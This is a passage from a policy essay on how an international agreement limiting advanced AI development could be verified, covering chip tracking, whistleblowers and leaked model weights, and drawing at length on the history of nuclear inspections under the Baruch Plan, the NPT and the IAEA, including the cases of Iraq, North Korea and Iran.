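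A secret project also needs people, and some of them might report it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A state would choose its staff for loyalty and watch them closely, so the real chances may be much lower. They will also fall if AI takes over more of the research. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. These could start sooner than most technical methods, but they would probably work better in the United States than in China, where whistleblowers have less legal protection.

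Intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects without the suspected state's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. Smaller states could rely on the United States and China to watch each other, because each would have a strong interest in catching the other's violations. But smaller states could not easily check an accusation based on secret intelligence.

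### Do several weak checks add up to a strong one?

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to verify compliance without the others, and a violator would have to evade all six. They regard satellite images and inspections of suspected sites as supplements, because a determined state could get around them.

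Suppose chip accounting has a 30% chance of catching a certain violation, checks on declared computing a 40% chance, and whistleblowers a 50% chance. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%, so the chance that at least one catches it is 79%.

However, these checks may fail together. A small, loyal team that used chips missing from the register might escape all three. Suppose a quarter of violations escape in this way. For the average chances to stay at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the three checks must catch the other violations with probabilities of 0.4, 0.53 and 0.67. The overall chance of detection is then 0.75 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.47 × 0.33), or about 0.68. In the worst case, the weaker checks catch only violations that whistleblowers would also report, and the overall chance is 0.5.

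If a state would gain three times as much from undetected cheating as it would lose if caught, the chance of detection must be at least 0.75 to deter it. Such a state might therefore comply if the chance were 0.79 but cheat if it were 0.68. More checks of the same kind won't raise that chance much if they share a weakness, such as relying on the same register or the same untrusted chips.

Baker and colleagues point out that trying to evade one layer can also increase the risk of being caught by another. To defeat the security features in its chips, a state might need engineers to find flaws or alter designs, and each of them could become a whistleblower.

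### Are chips like uranium?

Scher and Thiergart want governments to track AI chips about as seriously as they track nuclear materials. The comparison works fairly well for chips but badly for the models trained on them.

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can inspectors count it?** | By weight, with some measurement error | Yes, one by one | No, because nobody can be sure how many copies exist |
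| **Does use consume it?** | Yes, in a reactor or a bomb | No, apart from wear | No |
| **Can a state make more?** | Yes, with special plants | Yes, with very advanced factories | Yes, by copying a file |
| **What could give it away?** | Radiation and the plants that make it | Power use and heat, as with other computers | Almost nothing |

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material, but inspectors learn less from the count about what the owner has done. Uranium put in a bomb is missing from the reactor, whereas a chip can do permitted work in the morning and forbidden work in the afternoon and look the same afterwards. Chips go out of date within years, while plutonium stays usable for thousands of years, though better algorithms partly offset this by making old chips more useful.

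Inspectors can't undo a leak of a model's weights. A model with a trillion eight-bit weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if a thief returned the drive, nobody could prove that no other copy existed. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, and some small models already run on a laptop. If a dangerous model leaked, inspectors would have to monitor every computer able to run it, which might include personal computers.

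Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to keep the weights of dangerous models in a few well-guarded data centres from the start. They also want governments to begin working on security early, because protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop.

### Is verification impossible?

Koonin (2026), a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, argues in the Hoover Institution working paper *Regulating AI Development* that there can be "No IAEA for AI". He says nuclear inspections have some effect because bombs require large plants and special materials. He places biological weapons between nuclear weapons and AI in how easily they can be detected, because companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and trials or a vaccination campaign may leave traces.

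AI is at the far end of Koonin's scale. Its chips are on sale, its methods are published, and anyone can copy weights in seconds. He says training a model with 70 billion weights on rented computers would look the same as weather forecasting. A determined developer could work from a bedroom with only a credit card and a cloud account. Like Dodge and Hochberg, he expects an agreement to restrain open societies but not closed ones.

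The bedroom scenario is the weakest part of his case. A single H100 chip would need about 79 years to perform 10^24 FLOP and 40,000 years to match Grok 4's training run. Somebody in a bedroom could adapt or misuse an existing model, but not train a leading one. Renting thousands of chips would speed up the run, but the cloud company that owned them would have records that inspectors could demand.

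Koonin is mostly right about what somebody could tell from outside a data centre, but a treaty would let inspectors in to see code, repeat some of the work and question staff. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking whether claims are plausible. Inspectors should be suspicious, for example, if a large AI company claimed to have used $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations. AI Frontiers is more confident than the technical researchers, and argues that on-site inspectors with broad access could make a secret training run as hard to hide as an unauthorised take-off at an airport. This is plausible for declared sites, but it does not address hidden ones.

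Koonin's pessimism is better justified for leaked weights and published methods. It may also be justified for hidden projects if strong AI needs only a few thousand chips, but inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding a project that needed hundreds of thousands. Nobody knows how many chips strong AI will need, but better algorithms lower the number every year, which makes Koonin more likely to be right.

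Koonin would replace a comprehensive treaty with agreements on a few dangerous uses, such as designing biological weapons or attacking the systems that control nuclear weapons. Fewer people would object to those limits, but they might be harder to check than a cap on training, as limits on military AI might be. Scher and Thiergart note that measurements such as power use are much the same whether a model is answering questions about sport or about cybersecurity. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to read what people had asked the model.

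## How did nearly every state come to accept nuclear inspections?

The first experts to design controls on atomic energy doubted inspections nearly as much as Koonin doubts an IAEA for AI. In early 1946, consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, wrote a plan for the US State Department. They thought inspections alone could not stop governments from misusing atomic industries, so they proposed that an international body own the dangerous parts. That plan failed within a year, and over the next half-century almost every government accepted inspections instead.

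### The Baruch Plan

The consultants' plan is known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, after the two men who oversaw it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the plan would have created an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would have owned all the raw material for bombs, from the mine onwards, and held a monopoly on every activity with military uses. It would have spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. States could still have run power stations, using fuel that the authority had treated to make it useless for weapons. No such treatment exists, though the consultants believed one did. The United States would have handed over its bombs only as the last step.

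Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a harsher version on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Baruch kept international ownership of the most dangerous activities but left mining and refining to private companies. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council would have been able to veto the punishment.

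Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on making or using atomic weapons. States would have had to destroy their existing bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would have punished violations under its own laws, and the veto would have remained. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have disarmed before anyone knew whether the controls worked.

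Each plan required the other side to take the first big risk. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept making bombs. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining strengths were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium supplies. The plan required it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue. The United States might also have used the survey to choose bombing targets.

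Suppose the finished agreement would have been worth 10 units to the Soviet Union, and that it would have lost 30 if it revealed its sites and the United States then abandoned the agreement. It should have gone first only if it saw at least a 75% chance that the Americans would complete the agreement. If the two sides could have split the survey into ten exchanges, with the Americans giving up something of equal value each time, the Soviet Union would have risked only 3 units on the first exchange and could have started if it saw a 23% chance of completion. But equal exchanges are hard to devise when only one side has the weapon.

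A better schedule would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin was fully committed to building his own bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, so they saw little need for concessions. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Baruch spent much of his effort trying to abolish the veto, although critics, including Acheson, pointed out that a veto could not stop states from acting outside the UN against a country that broke the treaty. In December, ten members of the commission voted for his plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland effectively killed it by abstaining. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

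Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed diplomacy would not have been enough. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength or leaders who were far more worried about an arms race. They caution that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Advocates of AI oversight can take some encouragement from the case, because within a year of Hiroshima a radical scheme had become the official policy of the only state with the bomb. But much of the support was shallow. Baruch and his team, for instance, were committed only to a deal that required no substantial American compromise.

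The order of steps should be less of a problem for the United States and China. Both have large data centres, so they could open similar sites to inspectors on the same day. They might still disagree about what counts as an equal step, since the United States has far more computing power.

### An agency with few powers

By the end of 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, and American secrecy had not contained it. That December President Eisenhower proposed a different approach to the UN General Assembly, which became known as Atoms for Peace. Governments would give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. States would receive this material in return for accepting controls, and nobody would have to give up a weapon first. In 1954 Congress changed the law so that American companies could export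 reactors. The United States then signed agreements with dozens of countries, which promised to use the technology peacefully and to let Americans check that they did.

The IAEA opened in 1957. It never became the store of nuclear fuel that Eisenhower had imagined, because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. Its safeguards covered only items that it had supplied or that states had agreed to place under them, so a country could have both inspected and uninspected reactors. India had fought for weak safeguards, arguing that strong ones would burden poor countries that needed help while exempting states that already had bombs. The Soviet Union was also hostile at first. The IAEA's statute requires the agency to work "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States".

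The Soviet Union got its way on the question that had preoccupied Baruch, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council can still veto penalties for violations. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the IAEA's board can report a violation to the Council but cannot punish anyone itself. The board now has 35 members, of which 13 hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology and 22 are elected by the other members.

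Inspectors started with small reactors in the early 1960s. The agency extended its rules to large reactors in 1964 and to reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, in 1966. By then the Soviet Union had come to support safeguards because it too wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

### The nuclear bargain

In 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Soviet government was especially afraid of a West German bomb. The main obstacle to a joint treaty was an American plan for a fleet of nuclear missile ships that NATO allies, including West Germany, would help crew. The United States dropped the plan, and in August 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts of what became the NPT. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970.

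The NPT distinguishes the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) from all other members, which renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, though with no deadline. Members are also assured that inspectors will visit their neighbours, which many governments probably valued more than the promise of disarmament.

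West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, and that American and British companies would gain an advantage because the NPT did not require inspections of their plants. In response, the United States and Britain offered in 1967 to open their civilian plants to the IAEA as well. In 1970 and 1971, negotiators wrote a model for the agency's comprehensive safeguards agreements. As Baker describes the system, each state declares the amount and location of all its nuclear material, and inspectors check those accounts with measurements and cameras. The inspectors normally worked at agreed points in declared plants, which protected commercial secrets but made it easier to hide an undeclared plant. West Germany ratified the NPT in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

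The superpowers applied much of the pressure to accept inspections. American allies such as West Germany and Japan could do without their own bombs because the United States had promised to defend them, and they knew that building one might put that promise at risk. The Soviet Union gave its allies less choice. It expected them to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it generally took back the used fuel from reactors it had sold them so they could not extract the plutonium.

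Suppliers of nuclear technology later put pressure on states to accept inspections by restricting exports to those that didn't. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It took the group until 1992 to agree to sell reactors and fuel only to states that had all their nuclear activities under safeguards. The rule exempted the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and in 2008 the group also made an exception for India.

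Several governments had refused to commit permanently in 1968, so the NPT required a conference after 25 years to decide how long it would last. In 1995 its members agreed, without a vote, to extend it indefinitely. The Cold War had ended, France and China had joined three years earlier, and the United States lobbied hard for the extension. To win over doubters, the members also agreed to seek a complete ban on nuclear tests, strengthen the treaty's regular reviews and work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban has still not entered into force. By making the treaty permanent, the states without nuclear weapons lost much of their leverage over the states that had them.

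The NPT now has about 190 parties. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

### Why did Sweden and South Korea give up the option?

A state with no reactors gave up little by joining, so the countries that could have built a bomb are more informative. Sweden was neutral, close to the Soviet Union and technically advanced. Its military leaders called for nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and its engineers planned reactors that would run on Swedish uranium and could also produce plutonium for bombs.

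Sweden's governing Social Democrats were split over building nuclear weapons, and the party's women's organisation was among the strongest opponents. From 1958 the government put off the decision and paid only for research into protection against nuclear attack, though it defined that loosely. During the delay, public opinion turned against the bomb, and the armed forces realised that it would take money from their aircraft and ships. American companies offered reactors and enriched fuel that were cheaper than the Swedish design, on condition that Sweden used them peacefully. Swedish officials also had reason to expect that the United States would help if the Soviet Union attacked. Sweden had already given up most of its weapons effort when it signed the NPT in August 1968.

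After the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea in 1971, a third of its force there, President Park Chung-hee, fearing for his country's security, began a secret nuclear weapons programme. His government arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France and looked for a suitable research reactor in Canada. India's nuclear test prompted the Americans to look more closely, and they discovered the programme. They threatened to block financing for South Korea's nuclear power stations and hinted that the alliance was at stake. Canada also refused to sell South Korea reactors unless it joined the NPT.

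South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975 but did not cancel the French plant until January 1976, after further American pressure. Its interest in nuclear weapons revived when President Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw the remaining American ground troops, and faded after he suspended the plan in 1979. So the treaty alone did not end that interest. South Korea also needed American protection against North Korea, which the United States could threaten to take away.

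In both countries, inspections mainly confirmed a choice the government had made for other reasons. Sweden decided the bomb was a poor use of its money, and South Korea decided it needed to keep its ally. Neither decision depended much on whether inspectors could catch a violation.

### How large is the inspection system now?

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 144 also had an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and makes it easier to look for undeclared nuclear work. Three NPT members still lacked the comprehensive agreements they should have had. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026, according to the EU (2026), which should leave only one member without an agreement.

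The other figures in the table come from the IAEA's annual report for 2024 and its shorter summaries of safeguards in 2022 and 2023.

| | Figure | Year |
|---|---|---|
| **Facilities and other locations visited** | More than 1,380 | 2024 |
| **Inspections and other checks on site** | More than 3,150 | 2024 |
| **Days in the field** | 14,302 | 2023 |
| **Seals checked** | 26,000 | 2023 |
| **Surveillance cameras** | 1,376 | 2023 |
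| **Safeguards staff** | 858 | 2022 |
| **Safeguards budget** | €152 million, plus €26 million in extra contributions | 2022 |

This is a small operation for a system that covers almost the whole world. The total days spent in the field are equivalent to having about 39 people there on an average day. An undated IAEA brochure puts the core group of inspectors at just over 275. The 2022 safeguards budget would have bought roughly 6,000 H100s at MIRI's price. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) reports a growing workload and a tight budget.

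The system can be this small partly because many of its members have almost nothing to inspect. In June 2025, 99 states had a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the usual duties for countries with little or no nuclear material. Thirteen of them still used an old version that does not require even a first report on their material. The IAEA says it can no longer draw any conclusion about those states. It has concluded that 75 states have all their nuclear material in peaceful use and show no sign of undeclared work, which is the strongest conclusion it can reach. It is still evaluating the evidence for another 63.

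States without large data centres could sign an AI agreement just as easily. But MIRI's register of chip clusters would almost certainly list many more sites than the IAEA visits, so checking them would require far more inspectors or much better instruments.

### Would the same conditions exist for AI?

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the NPT, which let them keep their own nuclear weapons. They had earlier failed to agree on the Baruch Plan, which would have taken nuclear weapons away from everyone, including the United States. MIRI's proposed ban is closer to the Baruch Plan because it would bind both leading powers. A pact more like the NPT would let the United States and China keep developing strong AI while they stopped other countries from doing so. The two governments might find that more attractive, but it would do nothing to prevent either of them from losing control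 of the AI it built.

The superpowers could also stop other states from getting nuclear weapons without endangering themselves, because each already had enough weapons to deter an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little to a state's security once it can be sure of striking back, whereas there is no obvious level at which more capable AI stops being useful. The two leaders in AI may therefore never feel secure enough to stop competing with each other, even if they agree that other states should be held back.

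South Korea could rely on American nuclear weapons instead of its own. A country that gave up strong AI might want a similar promise of protection from an ally that had it, but under a complete ban no ally would. If the ban worked, though, the country's enemies wouldn't have strong AI either, so it would need less protection.

Supporters of oversight can also offer benefits, as the IAEA did. Wasil and colleagues suggest sharing safe applications of AI with states that join. This worked for nuclear energy because most countries could not build reactors themselves and could use them without having a bomb. It would be harder with AI because anybody can download a capable model without signing a treaty. New chips are probably the nearest equivalent to reactor fuel, because few countries can make them and buyers need more every few years. But states would also be giving up more than they did in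 1968. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the economic value of nuclear technology was still unclear in the 1940s, while companies worldwide already use AI.

Everyone who negotiated over nuclear weapons knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a future technology may not cause such visible harm before governments have to decide how to control it. A disaster might help persuade them to accept limits, but its effect would depend on the kind of disaster. Hiroshima frightened people into supporting international control, but it also convinced Stalin that he needed a bomb quickly. If a government used AI to win a war, its rivals would probably conclude that they quickly needed the same technology. An accident that badly hurt the country whose own AI caused it would be a much better argument for limits.

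The largest difference may be time. Twenty-two years passed between Baruch's speech and the opening of the NPT, and another 27 before its members made it permanent. Four more countries tested nuclear weapons during the first 22. By common counts, about thirty states have at least explored building nuclear weapons and ten have built them. Most people would call that a success for nuclear diplomacy, given what Kennedy expected, but the same record would be a failure for AI oversight if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a worldwide catastrophe.

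AI negotiators could borrow the IAEA's forms of agreement and much of its experience with accounts, seals and cameras. Governments can also move quickly once they have the groundwork. They wrote the model agreement for comprehensive nuclear safeguards in less than a year, but by then inspectors had been visiting reactors for nearly a decade. No treaty has yet given inspectors that kind of practice in AI data centres.

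## Where did nuclear inspections fail?

Governments that got the bomb, or came close, did so by staying outside the NPT, building plants that inspectors did not know about, or throwing the inspectors out. Inspectors became good at checking the plants that states declared. Baker found no state under comprehensive safeguards that had tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a declared plant, though Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to. The IAEA defines a bomb's worth as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. It aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the loss of that much of the most sensitive material. Critics say a bomb might need only a half to an eighth as much.

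### States that never joined

India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the NPT, so it did not bind them. IAEA inspectors could visit only the plants these countries had agreed to open, usually because a foreign supplier insisted. In Pakistan, inspectors checked the fuel at a Canadian-built power reactor in Karachi but could not enter the enrichment plant at Kahuta. Pakistan built that plant using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had copied while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s.

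Israel let American officials, not the IAEA, visit its reactor at Dimona several times in the 1960s. They never found the underground plant where Israel separated plutonium, reportedly because the Israelis had bricked up the lifts to it. By the end of the decade, American intelligence had concluded that Israel probably had a bomb, which Israel has never confirmed. The visits stopped in 1969.

India, Israel and Pakistan faced little punishment for building nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When India and Pakistan tested bombs within weeks of each other in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions, then lifted most of them in 2001. The network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan also sold centrifuge technology, used to enrich uranium, to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so help from a country outside the treaty made it easier for members to cheat. A country that stayed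 out of an AI agreement could help members cheat more easily still, by publishing a model's weights.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa also stayed outside the treaty while it enriched uranium and built six bombs. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and foreign pressure stopped the test, but the programme continued. F. W. de Klerk ended it after he became president in 1989. The Cold War was winding down, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and he wanted to end the country's isolation. Engineers dismantled the bombs before South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, but de Klerk did not reveal that the bombs had existed until March 1993.

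Inspectors then had to judge whether South Africa had kept any material back. Uranium that enters an enrichment plant has to leave as product or waste, or stay in the equipment, so inspectors used years of operating records to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium the plant could have made. They compared the estimate with South Africa's declaration. The waste was hard to measure, and officials had destroyed many of the weapons documents. But the government let inspectors interview staff and visit any site they asked for, and the inspectors found no sign that anything was missing.

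A state that wants to be believed can therefore prove a lot, even years later. A state giving up a secret AI project could hand over its chips and training records, but it could not prove that it had kept no copy of the model's weights.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq was a member of the NPT and cheated. In the 1980s, inspectors visited its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared uranium in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi engineers were trying to enrich uranium with huge electromagnets elsewhere on the site and at larger plants unknown to the inspectors. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and then dropped it as inefficient, so few people were looking for it.

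The IAEA already had the right to request a special inspection of an undeclared site. But according to Baker, governments thought these inspections appropriate only when there was credible evidence of a violation, which inspectors could rarely get without visiting the site.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to make a bomb quickly, using highly enriched fuel from the reactors that inspectors visited. Baker says the plan failed because American-led bombing happened to destroy other equipment Iraq needed for it. The safeguards might have revealed that the fuel was missing, but perhaps not soon enough.

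After Iraq's defeat in 1991, a Security Council resolution gave inspectors far greater powers. A defector described the electromagnets, and when inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying them away, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The inspectors later destroyed much of the programme, including sites the bombers had not known about. Without the war, Iraq might have had a nuclear bomb within a few years.

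The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report its uranium mines, its centrifuge factories, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material and the other buildings on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice, and sometimes with only two hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples at any other location, since tiny particles on a wall or a bench may show that somebody has enriched uranium nearby. A state that says it cannot admit them must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them in another way.

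The protocol is voluntary. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had one in force alongside comprehensive safeguards, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the safeguards, and four had neither. The IAEA's total of 144 protocols is higher because it includes those of nuclear-armed states. Egypt and Saudi Arabia had not signed a protocol. Algeria had signed one in 2018 but not brought it into force, as the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows. Brazil opposes making the protocol the standard, arguing that a voluntary confidence-building measure should not become a legal duty, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

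Baker knows of no major failure in a country that had both comprehensive safeguards and an Additional Protocol. This is encouraging, but the protocol is voluntary and the countries most likely to cheat are the least likely to accept it, so it is hard to tell how many would-be cheats it has stopped.

Inspectors also still depend on spies to find undeclared sites. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities. In North Korea, Syria and Iran, it learned of them mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the fourth, it had special powers after the war. The protocol may help mainly by letting inspectors act on a tip and produce findings that other governments will believe.

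### North Korea was caught and left

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It told inspectors that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. The IAEA's laboratories showed that this was false. One form of plutonium decays into another element, americium. Separation removes the americium, so laboratories can date the separation by measuring how much has built up since. The North Korean samples had several dates, which meant that there had been several rounds of separation and perhaps much more plutonium than it had declared.

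American satellite photographs pointed to two hidden waste sites that might have settled the matter. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave at three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed the evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The United States considered bombing the site but feared that North Korea would retaliate against South Korea. The two governments agreed that October that North Korea would freeze its plutonium work in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, which were never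 finished.

Inspectors monitored the freeze on North Korea's plutonium program for eight years. In October 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it again announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, claiming that it owed only one more day of notice because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal a day before the notice period ended. It began extracting plutonium from the spent fuel that inspectors had been monitoring, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb.

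Inspectors in North Korea did their job well, catching a false declaration within months from a few samples. But China was unwilling to support penalties in 2003, and the Security Council did not impose any until 2006. MIRI's draft AI agreement requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, which might help with a government that cares about the law, but North Korea expelled inspectors before it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

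### What can inspectors still see in Iran?

Iran joined the NPT in 1970. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that the government was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, though Baker finds it convincing that American intelligence had already told the IAEA. Under the rules Iran then followed, it did not have to describe a new plant until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. But inspectors soon found that Iran had broken the rules by not reporting uranium imports and experiments. In 2009 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, shortly before Western governments announced it.

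The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. In 2015 Iran accepted a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It limited enrichment to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in bombs, and allowed close monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. IAEA inspectors reported that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018. According to Wasil and colleagues, it complained, among other things, that the deal did not limit Iran's missiles, and critics feared that Iran might still cheat in secret. Iran began breaking the limits in 2019, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. It later enriched uranium to 60%. As far as outsiders know, the closer inspections ended because the political bargain collapsed, not because Iran had deceived the inspectors.

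On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft joined on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA had "no indication" before the war of a systematic programme to build a weapon, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*, and Iran denies wanting one.

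The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on how visits could resume, and inspectors returned to many of the undamaged plants. Iran cancelled the agreement in November, when the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding information about its uranium. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since then, inspectors have entered only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the Bushehr power station. Another of the 22 is a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors don't know exactly where it is, because the June 2025 attacks forced them to cancel their first visit.

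In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not locate the 440.9 kilograms or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times's *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency also could not conclude that Iran had kept the material in peaceful use. Satellites can show vehicles at a tunnel entrance but not what they carry. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, confirmed signs of movement around Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex that inspectors have never entered, according to Jornal do Comércio's *AIEA perde visibilidade sobre programa nuclear do Irã e não vê inspeções* (2026).

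Iran told the IAEA that attacks and threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in September 2026 that no technical or safety reason kept inspectors out and that Iran could not suspend its obligations (UK government, 2026). They are probably right about the law, and the IAEA agrees. But an inspector who found Iran's uranium would also be showing Iran's enemies where to strike. In November the US government was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said the reward might tempt inspectors to spy.

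The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, with 23 votes in favour, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). Members of Iran's parliament have drafted bills to leave the NPT. A senior lawmaker said in late November that parliament would pass one quickly if the leadership decided to withdraw, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

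*Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out that governments have never agreed on what counts as non-compliance. This lets the agency's board judge unusual cases on their merits, but it also makes the board's findings easy to misrepresent. When the board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025, it did not conclude that Iran was building a bomb or authorise an attack. Iran accuses Israel and the United States, which then bombed it, of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Governments considering AI inspections will have noticed how quickly the bombing followed the finding.

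### Did bombing nuclear sites help?

Israel had attacked nuclear sites in other countries before, with different results.

| | Iraq, 1981 | Syria, 2007 | Iran, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | A French-built reactor that was not yet running | A secret reactor, probably built with North Korean help | Enrichment plants and other sites |
| **Access before the attack** | Under IAEA safeguards | None, because Syria had not declared it | Almost daily inspections in the country |
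| **What followed** | A larger, secret programme, but no bomb by 1991 | No known attempt to rebuild | Damaged plants, and uranium that inspectors cannot find |

Supporters of the 1981 raid say that without it Saddam Hussein might have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, argues that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm plan. After the raid, Saddam gave a secret programme a clear goal and far more money and staff. Both could be partly right, since the raid closed one route to the bomb and may have made Iraq more determined to find another. The raid also drove the work away from the reactors inspectors were watching.

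Syria is the best example in favor of using force, because it did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed. Western intelligence agencies told the IAEA about the reactor only after the attack. According to Baker, Syria then claimed that some suspicious material was for shielding hospital radiotherapy rooms, although the shipping papers said it was for filtering acid. The IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, and the Council did nothing. But Syria was poor, depended on foreign help and fell into civil war that year, so a stronger state might respond differently to an attack.

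Grossi said in November 2025 that the June strikes had delayed Iran's ability to get a bomb "considerably", but that a country with the knowledge could rebuild. President Trump said they had "obliterated" the programme. Both claims are hard to check because the strikes also ended most inspections. The IAEA and Western governments believe that most of the 60% uranium survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan*. If so, the attackers destroyed much of the equipment that inspectors could watch and lost track of the most important material. It is too early to say whether the delay was worth that, and the answer would change if Iran built a bomb.

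### Did the regime work?

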